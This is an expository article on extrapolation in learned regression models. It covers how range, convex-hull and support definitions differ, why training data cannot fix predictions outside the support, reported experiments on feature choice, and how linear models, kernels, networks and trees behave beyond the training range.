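# Extrapolation beyond the training range in learned regression models, and the limits of covariate-shift methods

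## What counts as predicting outside the training range?

Regression predicts a number from other numbers by learning from examples that contain both. A table of floor areas and sale prices, for example, is enough to fit a rule that returns a likely price for a house of any size. Extrapolation, loosely, is using such a rule on inputs unlike those in the examples. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) gives the case of a drug trial in adults whose results someone wants to apply to infants. The fitted rule returns a number for an infant just as it does for an adult, and nothing in the output marks the difference. A more careful definition is needed to decide when a prediction counts as extrapolation, because the obvious tests give different answers.

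### The regression setting

The inputs, also called covariates or predictors, form a list x of d numbers. The output, or label, is a single number y. They are related by y = f(x) + noise, where f is the true function and the noise is the effect on y of everything not included in the inputs. For example, if floor area is the only input, noise is why two houses with the same floor area seldom sell for the same price. If the noise averages to zero at every x, then f(x) is the conditional mean, or the average output among all cases with input x.

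A training set consists of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an independent draw from the training distribution. Fitting a model usually means picking, from some family of functions, the function f̂ with the smallest average squared error on those pairs:

(1/n) Σ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The model's user cares about the same squared error averaged over future cases, which come from the test distribution. In their review of the field, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain that the best possible prediction at x under squared error is the conditional mean, and that the usual theoretical guarantees require the test and training distributions to be identical. Extrapolation is only one way to violate that requirement.

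Labelled data contain inputs with their outputs, and unlabelled data contain only inputs. Unlabelled test inputs come from the test distribution, and the modeller has them before finalising the model. For example, an estate agent moving into a new town might have a list of every floor area there but no sale prices. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) separates the field of domain adaptation, where the modeller has some data from the test distribution, from that of domain generalisation, where the modeller has none.

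A toy problem illustrates most of the difficulties. Suppose the true function is y = x², there is no noise, and the training inputs are uniform on [0, 2], so every training output lies between 0 and 4. A user wants the output at x = 4. The correct answer is 16, four times the largest possible training output, and collecting more data from the same distribution will never produce an input above 2.

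### Range, hull and support

The word "extrapolation" has had several meanings. In the 1940s, Kolmogorov and Wiener used it to mean predicting the future of a random process from its past. In regression, researchers commonly use three tests to decide whether a point is outside the training range.

The simplest definition treats each input variable separately. A variable's training range is the interval between its smallest and largest training values, and a point is outside if any of its coordinates falls beyond the corresponding interval. Software can check this by storing each variable's minimum and maximum.

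A stricter test uses the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull fits inside the box formed by the training ranges, so any point outside the ranges is also outside the hull. With one input variable, the two tests are the same.

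The support is the region where the training distribution can produce points, so it does not depend on the particular sample. Chen and Xia formally define it as the set of points x for which every open set around x has positive probability. In the toy problem, the support is [0, 2], but the training range of a sample of 1,000 points might run from 0.002 to 1.998. An input of 1.9995 would then be outside the training range but inside the support.

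The point x = 4 is outside on all three counts, but with two input variables the three criteria can disagree. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study problems in which each training case has only one active input, such as tests of single drugs, while the predictions are for combinations. Suppose that each dose runs from 0 to 1 and that the training data cover both ranges fully. The support then consists of two line segments along the axes. A combination of 0.4 of each drug is within both ranges and within the hull, which is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A combination of 0.9 of each is within the ranges but outside the hull. Neither combination is in the support, since no single-drug test can produce it. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, use the term "out-of-combination" for cases like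 these, where the training data include each input's value but not the two values together.

| Point | Training ranges | Convex hull | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 in the toy problem | outside | outside | outside |
| 0.4 of each drug | inside | inside | outside |
| 0.9 of each drug | inside | outside | outside |
| New uniform point in a 100-dimensional cube, 1,000 training points | inside with probability 82% | outside, almost certainly | inside |

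### What high dimension does to the tests

The last row of the table reverses the drug example, because the support test is now the more lenient one. If n training points and one new point are all drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional cube, there is no distribution shift, and the new point is in the support by construction.

On any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 values. It is the smallest with probability 1/(n + 1) and the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), so it falls within the training range with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). Because the coordinates are independent, the probability of falling within all d ranges is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d. For n = 1,000, that is 99.8% with one input variable, about 82% with 100 and about 14% with 1,000. With enough variables, a new point from the same distribution as the training data will almost always fall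 outside the training range on at least one of them.

New points stop landing in the hull much sooner. The chance that a new uniform point lands there equals the expected share of the cube's volume that the hull fills. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved in 1992 that, as d grows, this share tends to 0 if n stays below about 2.14^d and to 1 if n stays above it. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) restates the theorem. At d = 100 the threshold is roughly 10³³ points, far more than any data set holds. For points in a ball, the threshold is about d^(d/2), or 10¹⁰⁰ at d = 100.

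In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) defined extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data. They argued that above about 100 dimensions, almost every new case lies outside that hull. Their experiments used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs). As they included more pixels per image, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell towards zero, long before they reached the full image.

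They also tested whether new images might fall inside the hull if a trained network described them more compactly, since images might occupy only a thin, low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values. When they picked 10 numbers at random from the 512 that a pretrained network computes for each image, at least 90% of the test images fell inside the hull. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and almost zero for CIFAR. A synthetic data set showed why. Its points lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions, and the number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the flat space containing the curve.

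The toy problem shows the same effect. If the model receives x² as a second input alongside x, the training points (x, x²) lie on a parabola, and no point of a parabola is a weighted average of other points on it. Every new input, even x = 1, is therefore outside the hull, although the second input adds no information. The support is still the stretch of curve between x = 0 and x = 2, which includes x = 1.

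In a reply titled *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. He compressed these with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and nearly all test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Whether a network "always extrapolates" therefore depends on the space in which the hull is drawn.

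His other finding is more relevant to choosing a definition. In a 16-dimensional version of the compressed space, about half the test images fell inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier got an image right. Hull membership added little, and its effect was not consistent across networks and data sets. The classifier was usually right about images just outside the hull if they were close to a training image, but images inside the hull were at risk of being misclassified if they were far from all training images. These were classifiers of small images, so the result applies to regression only by analogy.

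The two sides disagree less about the hull than their titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues also concluded that whether a point lies inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will predict it, and they called for better geometric definitions. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, judges that both accounts are probably right, because most predictions of deep networks fall outside the hull but still lie close to the surface that the data occupy. If so, the claim that models are "always extrapolating" is true under the hull definition but is of little use for judging the risk of error.

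### Why the support is the better line

From here on, extrapolation means prediction at inputs outside the support of the training inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann use the same definition because ordinary assumptions such as smoothness are enough for a growing sample to reveal the conditional mean inside the support, but the training distribution does not determine it elsewhere unless the modeller assumes something more. Neither the ranges nor the hull marks this boundary, since both count ordinary points as outside when d is large and both can count a gap in the data as inside. *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of mixtures of pesticide exposures, uses the hull as its working test but acknowledges this second problem, noting that parts of the hull may have little or no data.

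Using the support also suits theory about test points far from the training data. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, prove error bounds for certain very smooth functions. The bounds hold for every test distribution within a given box larger than the training box, so they depend on where the test points can lie and on nothing else about their distribution.

The support test is hard to apply because the support can't be observed directly. Pfister and Bühlmann note that it is often unknown and hard to estimate, especially with several inputs. A range check takes one line of code and is still a sensible warning, because if the support is a box with known sides, any point beyond those sides is certainly outside it. The support test is also all-or-nothing. It treats a region that contains one training point in a million the same as a region full of data. If the inputs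 are normally distributed, their density is positive everywhere, so no point is ever outside the support.

### Weak extrapolation, covariate shift and overlap

In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) studied prediction in regions with few training samples, which they called "weak" extrapolation. They observed in a footnote that one could reserve "extrapolation" in a narrow sense for "prediction in regions with no training samples". In terms of distributions, narrow extrapolation is prediction outside the support of the training distribution, and weak extrapolation is prediction where training inputs are possible but rare.

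The weak kind includes cases where training data are very sparse in part of the test region, as in the regression example from Sugiyama and colleagues. The training inputs followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs followed one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Half of the test inputs exceed 2, but only about 2% of the training inputs do, or three or four points in their sample of 150. Sugiyama and colleagues described this as an extrapolation problem, and a plot of the data looks like one. It is still the weak kind because both distributions have the whole real line as their support, so a larger training sample would eventually fill in the region above 2. In the toy problem, no amount of training data would cover x = 4, so success on their example does not show that a method can handle that point.

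Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution between training and test while the distribution of the output given the input stays the same. In the toy problem, drawing test inputs uniformly from either [1, 2] or [3, 5] would be a covariate shift, as long as y = x² holds throughout.

Overlap requires a positive density of training inputs wherever there are test inputs. Test inputs on [1, 2] satisfy this condition, but those on [3, 5] violate it. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, divides by the training density, so it cannot be used for test inputs on [3, 5].

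Many papers, such as *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023), require a stronger version, which puts a fixed cap on the ratio of test density to training density. According to *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017), which analyzes the same condition for comparisons of treated and untreated groups, such a cap becomes more restrictive as the number of inputs grows. With many inputs, a new point can therefore lie well inside the support, and so pass the support test, yet fall in a region that the training data hardly ever reach.

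## Why can training data not settle what happens outside their range?

Take the toy problem again, where y = x² and the training inputs are uniform on [0, 2]. Pick any number c and define a rival function:

g(x) = x² + c·max(0, x − 2)²

The second term of g is zero up to x = 2, so g equals x² at every possible training input. At x = 4, x² is 16 but g is 16 + 4c, which is 20 when c = 1 and 0 when c = −4. Choosing c suitably can make g(4) any number.

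x² and g produce any given training set with the same probability, so a learning method returns the same model whichever function is true. Suppose that model predicts p at x = 4, where x² equals 16 and g equals 16 + 4c. These two values are 4|c| apart, so p must be at least 2|c| away from one of them. This holds for every learning method and every sample size.

The rival function and its slope are continuous, and only its curvature jumps at x = 2. Replacing the square with a higher power moves the jump to a higher derivative, and using c·e^(−1/(x − 2)) above x = 2 removes it. Requiring more derivatives to exist therefore does not rule out such rivals.

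Smoothness limits the error between training points. If straight lines join neighbouring training points of x², the largest error in a gap of width h is h²/4. Eleven evenly spaced points on [0, 2] leave gaps of 0.2 and an error of at most 0.01, and 101 points reduce it to at most 0.0001. As the gaps shrink, a function that matches x² at every training point but differs from it by a fixed amount somewhere between them must bend more and more sharply, so any fixed limit on bending eventually rules it out. With noisy observations, the error still shrinks, but more slowly. *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation* (2025) derives the best error rate that any method can achieve from m noisy observations of a smooth function, and this rate approaches the noise-free rate continuously as the noise goes to zero. At x = 4, however, the nearest possible training input is 2 away no matter how large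 the sample is.

Pfister and Bühlmann describe the same problem in terms of probability. Outside the support, the training distribution has no cases to average over, so it does not define a conditional mean there. They introduce a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns a distribution of outputs to every input, including inputs that never occur in training, so that predictions there can be right or wrong. A causal model would also work, since it specifies what the output would be if someone set the input to x. Either one defines a target at x = 4, but the training distribution determines the rule only on the support.

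A quantity is identified if the training distribution and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely. Without further assumptions, f(4) is not identified. More data cannot change this, because even an infinite sample would determine only the training distribution.

### How far apart the candidates can be

The range of values a function could take outside the support depends on which functions the modeller is willing to consider. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, defined a measure of this range called extrapolation uncertainty. For a given class of functions, the extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest possible gap, at any point within δ of the support, between two functions in the class that are equal everywhere on the support. This measure assumes perfect knowledge of the function on the support, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from a finite sample.

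They worked it out for three classes:

| Class of functions | Extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| L-Lipschitz (slope never steeper than L) | 2Lδ |
| Monotone (never decreasing, or never increasing) | infinite |

The extrapolation uncertainty is zero for straight lines because two lines that coincide on an interval coincide everywhere. A zero means that the data determine the prediction within the class, but it does not guarantee accuracy if the class is wrong. In the toy problem, the straight line with the smallest average squared error on [0, 2] is 2x − 2/3, which gives about 7.3 at x = 4. Quadratics also have zero extrapolation uncertainty, and the best-fitting one gives 16.

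For a Lipschitz function, the value at the edge of the support is known, and beyond it the function can rise or fall at a rate of up to L. The toy function x² reaches 4 at x = 2, so with L = 8 its value at x = 4 could be anything from −12 to 20. The steepest slope of x² on [0, 2] is 4, and a modeller who took L = 4 from the data would get a range of −4 to 12, which misses the correct answer. Limits on slope or curvature can still give useful bounds, but they are assumptions about the region without data.

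Knowing that a function never decreases still leaves infinite uncertainty about its values outside the training range. An increasing function that reaches 4 at x = 2 can stay almost flat after that or rise to any height. Shen and Meinshausen's own method, engression, avoids this problem for monotone functions by assuming that the noise affects the input before the function is applied.

### Near agreement under noise

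Candidates in practice seldom agree exactly on the training region, and real outputs are noisy. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, asked how well any procedure can choose between two known functions in this case. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions over the training inputs, σ the standard deviation of normally distributed noise, and n the number of training points. They proved that no procedure using only the training data can guarantee a probability of choosing correctly above

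Φ(√n·ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The guarantee has to cover both cases, since a procedure that always chose the first function would be right whenever that function was true.

The proof treats the n outputs as a point in n-dimensional space. If either function generated the data, this point would scatter around a centre whose coordinates are that function's values at the training inputs. The two centres are typically about √n·ε apart. The best procedure picks the nearer centre, and it picks the wrong one when the noise towards that centre exceeds half the distance between the two.

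With n = 100, ε = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives a probability of choosing the correct candidate of at most Φ(0.5), or about 69%, compared with 50% for a random guess. Raising this maximum to 95% takes about 1,080 data points, and a hundred times as many if ε is ten times smaller. For the candidates x² and g, ε is exactly zero, so the maximum stays at 50% for every n.

Cross-validation is subject to the same limit because it chooses a model using only training data. It splits the data into parts, fits each candidate on all parts but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. The limit also applies to a choice based on training error or on a randomly held-out test set. A held-out point at x = 1.3 shows how well a model does at 1.3, where the candidates nearly agree.

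This argument differs from the "no free lunch" theorem, an older result that all learning algorithms have the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible way of assigning outputs. That theorem requires an unrestricted set of functions, so it no longer applies once the functions are assumed to be smooth. Aguilar and colleagues need only two functions, which can both be arbitrarily smooth. Further smoothness assumptions don't help if both functions satisfy them.

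### What data just past the boundary can do

A few outputs from outside the training region can distinguish between candidates that no amount of data inside the region can tell apart. Aguilar and colleagues showed that, with n_V points in a strip next to the boundary, the best test between two known candidates picks the right one with probability Φ(√n_V·ε_V / 2σ), where ε_V is the root-mean-square difference between the candidates at those points.

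Suppose that in the toy problem c = 1, σ = 0.2, and we collect 100 new points spread evenly over [2, 2.5]. The two candidates differ by (x − 2)² there, so ε_V is about 0.11 and the test picks the right one more than 99% of the time. But the test only separates the candidates being compared. The function x² + c·max(0, x − 2.5)² equals x² on all of [0, 2.5], so the new data can't distinguish those two functions, and the original problem remains beyond x = 2.5.

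Aguilar and colleagues also tried this as a way of choosing features. The true function was sin(x) with noise of 0.01, and the 200 training points lay on [−π, 0]. They compared four linear regressions, which used sine and cosine features, a polynomial of degree 7, a polynomial of degree 9, and x alone. Five-fold cross-validation selected the sine and cosine features in 244 of 300 runs (81.3%) and one of the polynomials in the other 56. Scoring the same four fits on 100 points from [0, π] selected the sine and cosine features in all 300 runs.

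That validation segment was as wide as the training region, which is a lot of extra data. Narrower segments gave lower accuracy, only 57% to 69% at a width of 0.02, depending on the number of points. The segment did not beat cross-validation until it was 0.16 wide, about 5% of the training region, where accuracy was 82% with 25 points and 90% with 100. At a width of 0.64, accuracy was about 99%.

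### Sine against polynomial

The main experiments show how the choice between nearly equal candidate functions affects actual models. The first pair was sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Their root-mean-square difference on [−π, π] is 0.0016, but at x = 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Each model was trained on 128 noise-free points from [−π, π] and tested on [π, 3π]. The score was the mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute true value, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%. Some models took x as input, and others took the Fourier features sin x and cos x.

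| Model | Input | Error on [−π, π] | Error on [π, 3π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Multilayer network | Fourier features | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | Fourier features | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | past values | not given | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | past values and Fourier features | not given | 1.0% |
| Sparse polynomial regression | x | 0.0% | above 9,999% |
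| Linear regression | Fourier features | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The multilayer network had five hidden layers of 256 units. Its error inside the training region was 0.3% with either input, but outside the region the errors for the two inputs differed by a factor of about 520. TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data, and TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, ran with fixed weights, so only the input format changed between their good and bad results.

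The Fourier features work because x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, so the training inputs already cover the feature values of every test input on [π, 3π]. The model interpolates in feature space, but extrapolating in x still depends on the assumption that the output repeats every 2π.

The training data did not supply the assumption that the pattern was periodic. When Aguilar and colleagues scored the models with Fourier features against the Taylor polynomial, each had an error of 99.8%. Sparse polynomial regression, which had failed badly on the sine, extrapolated with an error of 0.0% when the training data came from the polynomial. TimesFM continued even the polynomial's data as a wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Its pretraining apparently biased it toward periodic patterns, which helps only if the true pattern is periodic.

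This experiment is an easy test of practical feature choice because one of the two features is the answer itself. A harder version used periodic functions of several inputs. With two inputs, the root-mean-square error outside the training region was 0.008 for the exact Fourier features, 0.258 for features with a frequency 10% too low, and 0.554 for raw inputs. Inside the training region, the features with the wrong frequency had a smaller error than the exact ones (0.004 compared with 0.008), so a modeller choosing by fit would have preferred them.

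### Power law against exponential

The second pair of functions was x² and the exponential 4^(x − 1). They are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The training set had 150 points on [1, 2] with noise of 0.2, and the test region was [2, 10].

A logarithmic transformation makes each function linear, since log y is linear in log x for x² and in x for the exponential. The table shows each model's error on [2, 10], measured against the function that produced its training data. The "matching" transformation is the one that makes that function linear.

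| Model | Transformation | Trained on x² | Trained on the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | matching | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| Linear regression | the other one | above 9,999% | 99.8% |
| Multilayer network | none | 85.1% | 100.0% |
| Multilayer network | matching | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| TabPFN | none | 80.3% | 100.0% |
| TabPFN | matching | 85.4% | 100.0% |
| TimesFM | none | 77.7% | 100.0% |
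| TimesFM | matching | 28.3% | 29.6% |

Here, having the right feature, log x, was not enough. The logarithm compresses the inputs, but the test inputs still lie outside the training range. Log x is between 0 and 0.69 for the training inputs and between 0.69 and 2.30 for the test inputs, so a model still has to continue a straight line into a region without data. Linear regression does so by construction. The multilayer network did not, and TabPFN kept its predictions within the range of the training outputs.

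Other problems gave the same result. For planets in the NASA Exoplanet Archive, Kepler's third law makes the logarithm of the orbital period linear in the logarithms of the planet's distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets closer than 0.5 astronomical units (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and tested on 481 farther out. With the logarithms as inputs, linear regression had an error of 3.8% and recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. With the same inputs, the multilayer network had an error of 60.9% and TabPFN had 27.6%. In a simulated chemical reaction whose rate depends on the product of two concentrations, supplying the product as a feature reduced linear regression's error to 0.0%. It reduced the multilayer network's error only from 24.4% to 16.9%.

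Using Fourier features for only some of the periodic inputs could increase the error. With four periodic inputs whose effects multiplied, the error was 0.353 with raw inputs and 0.009 with exact Fourier features for all four, but between 0.503 and 0.599 with Fourier features for only one, two or three. Even with every feature correct, the network needed roughly 4^d training points for the most complex functions of d inputs, which is 65,536 for d = 8.

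One of their tests was to classify photographs of tissue as tumour or normal. A network trained on images from three hospitals had an AUC of 0.998 on new images from those hospitals and 0.754 on images from a fourth. (Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.) Correcting the colours with a physical model of how tissue dyes absorb light raised the fourth hospital's score to 0.984. Simply standardising the colours of each image gave 0.987, so the physical model added nothing beyond the useful assumption that overall colour is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

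These experiments show that a model can fit well inside the training region and still make very large errors outside it, for both small networks and large pretrained ones. They do not test the probability bound. The sine data had no noise, and for x² against the exponential the bound is practically 100%, so someone who knew both candidates could have told them apart. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge this.

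### The apparent exception: analytic functions

Analytic functions, a very flexible class, seem to be an exception to this argument. A function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near every point, as polynomials, exponentials and sines do. If two analytic functions are equal on an interval, however short, they are equal everywhere that both can be extended. The rival g is not analytic because its curvature jumps at x = 2. Anyone who assumed that f was analytic and knew its exact values on [0, 2] could therefore, in principle, work out f(4).

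An analytic function's values on one region determine its values elsewhere only if they are known exactly. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if the known values carry any error, however small, they place no limit on the function's value anywhere outside that region. For example, Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1] and grow very fast outside it. In the toy problem, shifting the degree-10 polynomial onto the training region [0, 2], multiplying it by 0.001 and adding it to x² gives an analytic function that stays within 0.001 of x² throughout that region but differs from x² by about 22,600 at x = 4.

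Any guarantee requires a further assumption, usually that the function stays below a known bound in a region of the complex plane around the data. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, calculated how far this assumption allows extrapolation. They considered equally spaced samples on [−1, 1], each with an error of at most ε, from a function that is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse around that interval. The ellipse's width depends on a parameter ρ > 1, and extrapolation can reach only as far as (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where the ellipse crosses the real line.

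Their method fits a polynomial by least squares and picks its degree with care. A higher degree captures more of the function but amplifies the errors in the samples, and the best degree balances the two. Apart from slowly varying factors, the error at a point x beyond the interval is then proportional to ε^α, with

α = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ

The exponent α is 1 at the end of the interval, where the error is about as large as the error in the samples. It falls to 0 at the edge of the ellipse, where no guarantee remains.

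Their example is 1/(1 + x²), whose graph is a smooth bump. The function becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i, which limits ρ to 1 + √2 and extrapolation to x = √2, or about 1.41. At x = 1.2, which is a tenth of the interval's length past its end, α is about 0.29. Samples accurate to the sixteen digits of ordinary computer arithmetic give about four correct digits there. A sample error of 0.01 grows to roughly 0.26 before the other factors in the bound are applied.

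No other method can do substantially better. Demanet and Townsend construct an analytic function that stays within ε of zero on [−1, 1] but grows outside that interval at the rate in their bound. This function cannot be distinguished from zero using samples with error ε, so every method fails on at least one of the two, just as every method fails on either x² or g. If the errors are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, more samples stop helping beyond a certain number. If the errors are independent random noise, averaging eventually reduces them, but the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the degree of the polynomial.

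How fast accuracy disappears depends on the region in which the function is bounded. Trefethen finds that the loss of digits is gradual if that region is a large disk around the data, but exponential if it is only a strip along the direction of extrapolation. In a strip of half-width 1, getting 3 correct digits at a distance of 2π requires starting with 45,000 correct digits. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) shows that functions that are analytic everywhere, such as x² and sin x, can be extrapolated as far as desired if the sample error is small enough and a further condition holds.

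The sine and its degree-9 polynomial are both analytic, so exact values on [−π, π] would tell them apart. Regression data are rarely that precise. With 128 random points and noise of 0.1, the best guaranteed chance of choosing correctly is about 54%, according to the bound from Aguilar and colleagues.

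## What do different regression models predict outside the range?

The training data in the toy problem do not determine the output at x = 4, but every fitted model still returns a number that depends on the model's form. The correct answer is 16. The table shows what several kinds of model predict at x = 4 after closely fitting y = x² on [0, 2].

| Model | Behaviour above x = 2 | Prediction at x = 4 |
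|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | same straight line | 7.3 |
| Regression tree, random forest, boosted trees | constant | just under 4 |
| Gaussian process with zero mean and squared-exponential kernel | returns to 0 | near 0 if the length-scale is short |
| ReLU network | straight line with the slope at the edge | about 12 |
| Tanh network | levels off | depends on the fit |
| Quadratic | same quadratic | 16 |

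Apart from the straight line, all of these models can match x² very closely on [0, 2].

### Straight lines and polynomials

Least squares fits a line's two coefficients to the data on [0, 2], and the same coefficients apply everywhere. The line 2x − 2/3 differs from x² by (x − 1)² − 1/3. This difference is at most 2/3 on the training range but about 8.7 at x = 4.

The quadratic gives 16 because the true function is a quadratic. Higher-degree polynomials also include an x² term, so they give 16 too when fitted to enough exact data. With noisy data they no longer do, because noise leaves small errors in the coefficients of the high powers, and those powers grow fastest outside the range.

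Chebyshev polynomials are again the worst case, because no other polynomial of the same degree that stays between −1 and 1 on the training range is larger at x = 4. The degree-2 polynomial equals 17 there, so a quadratic fit that stays within 0.01 of the true values on [0, 2] is off by at most 0.17 at x = 4. With the same accuracy on [0, 2], a degree-3 fit could be off by about 1 and a degree-5 fit by about 34.

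### Gaussian processes and other kernel methods

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods predict with a weighted sum over the training points:

f̂(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. As x moves away from the data, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, and so does the prediction. If the only training point were (2, 4), the prediction at x = 4 would be 0.54 for ℓ = 1 and 0.001 for ℓ = 0.5.

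With many training points, the weights can be large and of opposite signs, so the curve may follow the trend for some distance before it falls. A long length-scale and nearly noise-free data delay the fall, so the prediction at x = 4 may still be well above zero.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The modeller chooses a prior distribution, updates it with the training data, and uses the mean of the updated distribution as the prediction. With common kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, the mean returns to the prior mean far from the data, and the variance returns to the prior variance (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*). The prediction therefore approaches 0 if the prior mean is zero, and 4/3 if the prior mean is the average training output.

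Support vector regression, another kernel method, adds a constant to the weighted sum of kernel terms. As Numata and Tanaka (2020) explain in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*, its predictions converge to that constant as those terms vanish.

A Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation, which grows away from the data but levels off at its prior value. Like the prediction, it therefore depends on the prior. If the modeller set the prior standard deviation to 1.8, the root-mean-square training output in the toy problem, a prediction of 0 at x = 4 would be about nine standard deviations from the truth.

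Predictions outside the training range depend on the kernel. The kernel x·x′ gives a straight line through the origin, and adding it to a squared-exponential kernel gives a curve that approaches a straight line far from the data.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree splits the inputs at thresholds and predicts the average training output in each region, or leaf. With one input, the last leaf has a lower threshold but no upper one, so x = 4 and x = 400 both fall in it. If the target is x² and the training points in that leaf cover [1.9, 2], the tree predicts about 3.8 for both inputs, which is the average of x² over that interval.

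A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Every prediction is an average of training outputs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The k-nearest-neighbours method has the same limit, since it averages the outputs of the k closest training points.

Boosting adds up a sequence of small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Each tree's prediction stays constant once an input passes the tree's last threshold for that input, so the sum also becomes constant and cannot continue a trend in any single input. With several inputs, however, the sum can exceed every training output, because boosting can combine the effects it has fitted for each input. For example, suppose that the training points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have outputs 0, 1 and 1. Boosted trees with one split each can fit these points exactly by adding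 an effect of 1 for each input, which gives 2 at (1, 1).

### Repairs to trees

The simplest fix is to replace each leaf's average with a linear regression on the points in that leaf. This gives a model tree, a method that dates from the 1990s. In the toy problem, a line fitted on [1.5, 2] predicts about 11.0 at x = 4, and the prediction approaches 12 as the leaf gets narrower.

Narrow leaves make the fitted slope unreliable. Suppose there are 100 training points on [0, 2] with noise of standard deviation 0.2. A leaf on [1.5, 2] holds about 25 points, and its prediction at x = 4 has a standard error of about 0.6. A leaf on [1.9, 2] holds about 5 points, and its prediction at x = 4 has a standard error of about 6.

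Numata and Tanaka built an ensemble of such trees. A standard forest puts each threshold halfway between two neighbouring training points, which produces steps where data are sparse. Numata and Tanaka instead drew each threshold from a normal distribution centred on that midpoint, so that combining many trees smooths the steps. They took the median of the trees' predictions because an outlier can distort a linear fit and make its prediction far off. On artificial data from y = x₁² + x₂² plus noise, the ensemble continued the trend beyond the training range, unlike a random forest and support vector regression.

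The gain was small on real data, in an experiment on predicting the water solubility of 1,290 compounds. In each of ten random splits, an anomaly detector picked out the 65 to 85 test compounds least like the training set. Accuracy did not improve significantly overall, though one compound's prediction was much better.

Andonovikj and colleagues put a Gaussian process in each leaf. Their trees are oblique, meaning that each split uses a weighted sum of the inputs instead of a single input, and the weights are random variables whose distribution the method learns. The prediction in a leaf is

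(1 − w) · (average output in the leaf) + w · (Gaussian-process mean)

The weight w depends on how far the new input is from the centre of the leaf's training inputs, relative to their spread. It is near 0 close to the centre and rises smoothly to 1 beyond a threshold, so the tree keeps its usual constant predictions within the training data and switches to the Gaussian process outside it.

One experiment compared regression trees with constant leaves and trees with Gaussian-process leaves on the target y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The training inputs lay in the cube [0, 1]³ and the hardest test inputs in [1.3, 2.0]³. Without noise, training outputs are at most 6, while these test outputs run from 7.8 to 12 and average 9.9. Constant leaves predict averages of training outputs, so their average error is at least about 3.9. The trees with Gaussian-process leaves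 had a substantially lower error, and their predicted uncertainty rose as the test inputs moved away from the training cube.

This target is linear, so ordinary linear regression would also have predicted it almost perfectly. Andonovikj and colleagues acknowledge that the prior and the kernel determine the direction and size of the extrapolation. On 20 standard data sets without deliberate extrapolation, the new leaves reduced the error on 14. That comparison somewhat favors the new leaves, because the team chose the kernel by its error on the test data.

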